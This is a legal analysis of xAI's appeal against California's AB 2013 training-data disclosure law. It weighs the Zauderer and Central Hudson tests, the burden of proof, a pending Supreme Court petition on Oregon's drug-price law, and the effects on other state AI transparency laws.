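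The argument about bias is stronger. xAI quoted a Senate analysis that said the law would help to "identify and mitigate biases", and argued that California was trying to influence models' output by putting pressure on the choice of training data. It added that developers might drop datasets that the state could regard as biased, even though the act doesn't require them to.

Bernal rejected this argument. He found nothing in the statute to suggest that California meant to regulate the models' output. xAI had also relied on a phrase in the same analysis about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he noted that it came from the California Labor Federation, which had lobbied on the bill, and not from the statute or a legislator. He is correct about the source of that phrase, but his point doesn't apply to the other passage, in which legislative staff themselves cited reducing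 bias as a benefit of the law.

A better answer to xAI's claim of viewpoint discrimination is that "bias" has a technical meaning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology gave the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which would predict weekend traffic badly. A diagnostic model trained only on older patients might miss symptoms in younger ones. A state can want buyers to know about such defects without preferring one political opinion to another. The word can also refer to political slant, and xAI reads it that way. But the act doesn't ask developers about bias in either sense, so xAI has to base its claim mostly on the legislative history.

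### How far does Zauderer reach?

If the speech is commercial, the court still has to choose between Central Hudson and Zauderer. xAI argues that Zauderer applies only when a state corrects misleading advertising. The lawyer in that case had chosen to advertise, and he had little interest in leaving out a fact that would keep clients from being misled. xAI argues that a company that would prefer not to speak at all is in a different position. It also argues that Central Hudson doesn't fit, because the Supreme Court has applied it to laws that restrict commercial speech, not laws that compel it.

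The Ninth Circuit has already rejected xAI's argument that Zauderer applies only to disclosures that prevent deception. *CTIA v. Berkeley* (2019) concerned a city ordinance that made phone retailers warn customers that carrying a phone close to the body could expose them to more radio waves than federal guidelines allow. The court held that the Zauderer test also applies to disclosures that further some other substantial interest, and it upheld a trial judge's refusal to block the ordinance.

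Both sides also use *NIFLA*. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the notice about state services because the notice did not concern the centers' own services and because abortion is a controversial topic. This reasoning helps xAI only if training data is controversial in a similar way. The Court also said it was not questioning health and safety warnings or "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". In a footnote to its Supreme Court brief, xAI acknowledged the health and safety warnings but did not mention the product disclosures, the part California needs.

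The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state, which is notable because free-speech groups are often wary of laws that compel speech. It argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that spread accurate information about commercial products, and said that AB 2013 does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. It also said that transparency helps people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers. That may be a good reason to pass such a law, but the point about citizens fits slightly awkwardly with treating the speech as commercial.

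Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued in more detail that the act does not dictate any wording. xAI writes its own summary and can add whatever explanation it likes, so it can correct any misleading impression. The group also said that xAI had dropped its earlier argument that the disclosures were not factual or were controversial. If so, xAI would have few arguments left once a court decided that Zauderer applies.

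Bernal applied the Central Hudson test rather than the Zauderer test. In a passage of the order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that AB 2013 was even further from Zauderer's original setting than an earlier case about advertising that was not inherently misleading, "tipping the scale toward Central Hudson". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology incorrectly wrote that he had relied on the Zauderer framework. PPC Land correctly reports that he applied Central Hudson, but it calls the alternative "the stricter Zauderer test xAI had urged". Zauderer is the more lenient test, and xAI argues against it.

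This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit had already applied *Zauderer* well beyond its original setting. Bernal did have support in *Stolfi*, where the court applied *Central Hudson*. Still, California may have won under a stricter test than it had to meet.

### Useful information or "consumer curiosity"?

Under *Central Hudson*, California needs a substantial interest to justify the law. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not enough by itself, but held that a state may act to reduce the gap between what sellers and buyers know. xAI says there is no real difference between these two interests, since a state can always claim that buyers will find a fact useful. It adds that any disclosure law would achieve the goal of transparency.

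The second point has some force against California's brief, in which the state claimed "an important governmental interest" in providing transparency to the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state has a stronger argument when it names a decision the information would improve. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology offered several such decisions. For example, a company buying an AI system may want to know whether the training data exposes it to copyright claims, and a financial adviser may have to explain to clients how a tool works.

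xAI finds some support in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, warned in a separate opinion that if consumer interest alone were enough, there would be no end to what states could make manufacturers disclose. But he voted to uphold the labels, partly because the government had required such labels for a long time. Training-data summaries have no comparable history.

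In its motion, xAI said it was "far from clear" that its disclosures would be of any value to consumers. It argued that people care how a model performs, and that its own model cards, which report test results, are more informative. Bernal replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make a useful evaluation from the information. He was surely right. xAI's claim was very hard to prove, because one well-informed corporate buyer who found the information useful would be enough to refute it.

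It is harder to say whether the law goes further than it needs to. xAI objected that the law covers every model released since 2022, including ones that hardly anyone still uses. It also complained of having to give an "exhaustive list of the raw datasets", but this overstates the burden, because the law requires a high-level summary.

The act is unclear about how much detail it requires, which also makes the state's First Amendment defense harder. An answer like "the Internet" would hardly burden xAI but would tell a corporate buyer almost nothing, while a more useful answer would strengthen xAI's objections.

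Bernal acknowledged that the record was underdeveloped on this point. He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, but not a likelihood. xAI came closer on this claim than on the other two.

### Must California justify the law now?

xAI's main objection on appeal is that Bernal excused the state from its burden of proof. If California must justify the law, xAI argues, it must do so now, and a court can't deny an injunction because the state might produce better evidence later.

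The objection is legally sound. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that whoever has the burden of proof at trial also has it at the preliminary injunction stage. The evidence on each side was about equal, so the government, which had the burden, lost. That case concerned religious freedom, but the Court drew the rule from an earlier free-speech case. The Ninth Circuit likewise requires a plaintiff to make only a colorable claim that a law infringes its speech, after which the government must justify the law. Bernal himself wrote that "the State must establish" that AB 2013 passes Central Hudson. If the record was too thin to tell whether the law goes too far, that should have counted against California.

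But xAI still has to show that the gap matters. Under intermediate scrutiny, a state's law must reasonably fit its goal but need not be the least restrictive means. The state can rely on common sense as well as studies. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's law although the state had no empirical evidence that such laws lower drug prices. California can already point to the text of the act, the legislature's reasons, and the general ranges and estimates that the act allows. The Ninth Circuit could find this enough, even if it thinks Bernal put the burden on the wrong party.

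The court could also apply Zauderer, which would make the missing evidence less important. California would still have something to prove, because the Supreme Court held in *NIFLA* that the state had to show its notice was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and the Knight First Amendment Institute both fault xAI for failing to show a burden, but under *NIFLA* the state must show that the burden is not undue. California does have one useful piece of evidence in the December disclosure, which by xAI's own account revealed no secrets. If that disclosure satisfies the act, the burden of complying is light, but xAI responds that the state has never said it does.

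Even a "distinct possibility" might help xAI under the Ninth Circuit's "serious questions" rule, if the hardships tipped sharply in its favor. But the December disclosure makes that harder to show too, because xAI would have to prove serious hardship from a law it may already have complied with.

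## What did the appeal judges ask, and what could their decision change?

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard xAI's appeal in Pasadena on 18 November 2026. Rawlinson asked whether citizens may reasonably want to know what goes into AI models. Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters.

Rawlinson's question is awkward for xAI because it is hard to answer no. Even if the answer is yes, California still has to show more, because consumer curiosity alone cannot justify a disclosure law.

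Forrest's question is awkward for California, and xAI had been making the same point since March. In its Supreme Court brief on Oregon's drug-price law, xAI argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach in *Stolfi* is circular, because a fact's usefulness to buyers both makes the speech commercial, which means a less demanding test applies, and helps the state pass that test. xAI suggested that under this approach a state could make Apple reveal whether its suppliers follow labor laws, or make Goldman Sachs publish the hours its junior bankers work.

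Some of these examples are less alarming than xAI intended, but the circularity is a problem. Oddly, California has a better answer to it under Zauderer, the more lenient test, because Zauderer doesn't cover opinions or controversial claims. Central Hudson has no such restriction, and xAI says a state can always meet the requirements it does have.

Judges often press hardest on the side they are inclined to favor, so these questions are a poor guide to the result.

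### If the court affirms

If the Ninth Circuit affirms Bernal's order, AB 2013 stays in force and xAI must keep complying while the lawsuit continues. A published opinion on the legal test would bind Bernal and every other federal trial judge in the circuit. Bernal could still reach a different view of the evidence later, because both sides can add to the record.

California would gain most from an opinion that applied Zauderer. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), Bernal suggested that he might find the disclosures purely factual and uncontroversial. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, the main First Amendment dispute left would be whether they unduly burden xAI, and xAI could offer evidence on that. It could also pursue its takings and vagueness claims, which might then be its best chance of winning.

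If the appeal judges applied Central Hudson, Bernal would have more to decide. He thought it was too early to tell whether the act requires more disclosure than its purpose needs. California would have to defend the breadth of the 12 topics, and xAI could propose narrower designs, such as a confidential filing with a regulator or an exemption for trade secrets. xAI could well win that argument later, since Bernal already sees a "distinct possibility" that it will succeed on this claim.

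The choice of test would also affect how often companies sue. Even intermediate scrutiny gives them a stronger basis for challenging and delaying disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told the outlet that repeated requests for preliminary injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". He advocates for California's side, but he is right that a delay can benefit a developer a lot, because a summary of a model's training data is of little use to a buyer after the developer has replaced the model.

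The judges could also affirm without settling much. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that some courts start with Central Hudson and, if the law survives, never decide whether Zauderer applied. Or the judges could leave the First Amendment question undecided and hold that xAI has not shown likely irreparable harm, since xAI itself says its December disclosure revealed no secrets. The case would then return to Bernal at roughly the stage where he paused it.

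### If the court sends the case back or blocks the law

The Ninth Circuit could find that Bernal made a legal error without deciding that xAI should get its injunction. The error it is most likely to find is in how he handled the burden of proof. If the judges agreed with xAI about that, they could set aside his order and tell him to decide the motion again with the burden on the state.

AB 2013 would stay enforceable in the meantime unless a court ordered otherwise. Bernal could take new evidence, and there would be more of it than in March because developers have now had their summaries online for most of a year. California could look for a hospital or business that used the summaries to choose a model, while xAI could try to show that hardly anyone reads them. xAI would much rather have the Ninth Circuit order the injunction itself. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional,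 xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports xAI's argument that consumer curiosity was the only interest California asserted in Bernal's court.

If the judges order an injunction, it could be narrow. For example, they could block only the two topics that require a developer to state a purpose and still require xAI to address the other ten. If they found the act too vague, California could respond by defining "high-level summary". If they accepted the takings claim, they might protect particular secrets and still require the rest of the summary. In each case Bernal would still have to reach a final judgment, and California could argue against making the temporary order permanent.

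An injunction might also protect only xAI. According to Popular AI, the company asked the court to stop California from enforcing the law against xAI. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore still have to publish the required summaries even if xAI wins. But they could use the same opinion to seek their own injunctions, and California might hesitate to enforce the law against anyone.

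The broadest win for xAI would be a holding that training-data summaries are not commercial speech, which would subject the law to strict scrutiny. California would still get a trial, but few laws survive strict scrutiny. But the three judges can't adopt xAI's whole theory, because *Stolfi* rejects its narrow definition of commercial speech and *CTIA*, the case on cell phone warnings, rejects its narrow reading of *Zauderer*. The panel could distinguish AB 2013 from the laws in those cases, but xAI would ordinarily need a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to overrule the precedents.

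### The drug-price petition at the Supreme Court

xAI has been working on the Supreme Court since before its appeal briefs were due. The drug makers' petition against *Stolfi* bears the name *PhRMA v. O'Day* because Sean O'Day now runs the Oregon department that enforces the law. PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, says that the Ninth Circuit chose the wrong First Amendment test and then misapplied it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). It also attacks the holding that companies in a highly regulated industry can't expect to keep their secrets.

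The justices have shown more than routine interest, asking Oregon for a response after it had waived its right to file one. The request came on 30 March, four days after xAI filed its supporting brief, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026). The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) opposed review in late May. PhRMA replied in June that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled disclosures was "novel" and deserved review.

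On 22 June the Court asked for advice from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there. According to Morgan, the Court does this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions it receives each term. He also quotes an estimate that the Court eventually hears 70 to 75% of those cases. That is probably too high, because the Court usually follows the Solicitor General's advice, which is often to turn the case down. The petition still appeared to be pending at the end of November, with no report of a government brief.

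If the Court takes the case, the effect on AB 2013 will depend on what it decides:

- It could limit commercial speech to proposals for a sale, as xAI wants. Bernal's reason for avoiding strict scrutiny would collapse, and so would any Ninth Circuit opinion that relied on *Stolfi*. xAI could then ask again for an injunction even if it had lost this appeal.
- It could rule against Oregon on narrower grounds, because that state makes companies explain in prose why they raised a price. This would threaten the two topics in AB 2013 about purposes much more than the dates or the size ranges.
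- It could reject the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about highly regulated industries. That would remove one of California's defenses to the takings claim, but xAI would still have to show that the act makes it publish a trade secret.
- It could uphold Oregon's law, and California would have firmer authority than it has now.

If the justices decline the case, *Stolfi* remains binding in the Ninth Circuit, though a refusal would not mean that they agree with it.

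None of this is likely to happen quickly. If the Supreme Court grants the petition after about mid-January, it will normally hear argument in the term that begins in October 2027. The Ninth Circuit may prefer to wait for the Supreme Court, but it doesn't have to.

### Would other AI disclosure laws fall too?

Transformer reports that legal experts fear a broad First Amendment ruling could endanger California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It adds that a win for xAI on takings or vagueness would probably threaten them less. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, where Sokhansanj and Arnold both work, makes a similar prediction about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It warns that xAI's reading of Zauderer would also cast doubt on common disclosure rules in finance and elsewhere.

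The warning is right about the reasoning but somewhat overstates the consequences. A Ninth Circuit opinion would bind courts in California, but judges in the circuits that cover New York and Illinois could disagree with it. A Supreme Court decision would apply everywhere, including to Congress, where House members have proposed an AI Foundation Model Transparency Act that would also cover training data. The drug-price petition is therefore the greater danger to laws outside the western states.

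xAI isn't waiting for either court before challenging other states. On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the Colorado AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The site calls this a second fight over transparency, but Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire. Colorado, too, lies outside the Ninth Circuit.

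SB 53 requires different disclosures from AB 2013. Developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the RAISE Act's requirements as similar. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not. These differences would make it much harder for a company to argue that SB 53 takes its property, so a takings win for xAI should do little damage to SB 53.

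Redaction doesn't resolve the compelled-speech objection, though, because a developer must still write and publish the rest of the document. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to this objection than AB 2013, because a risk assessment involves judgment, unlike a collection date. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children. It applied strict scrutiny because the businesses had to "opine on" whether children might see harmful content. It has also rejected mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, reasoning that scientific disagreement about the danger made the warnings controversial.

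Scientists also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so a win for California under Zauderer because facts about datasets are uncontroversial might not protect a safety law like SB 53. SB 53's defenders would have to argue that a framework only describes what a developer does and leaves it free to state its own view of the danger. They could cite a stronger public interest than AB 2013's defenders can, since preventing a catastrophe is more likely to count as compelling than helping someone choose a chatbot. SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to a state agency, and a ruling about statements to the public might not affect that duty.

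The court could address xAI's worry about limits without rejecting every disclosure law. Sokhansanj and Arnold see a rough pattern in recent decisions, in which judges are more wary of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that tell users how it works. They stress that this is not a formal rule, but they advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect those facts to the product. A court that adopted this distinction could uphold most of AB 2013 and still rule out a law like the one in xAI's example, which forces a car maker to rate a rival's SUV. Legislators would then need to examine closely any provision that makes a developer say how dangerous its own model is.
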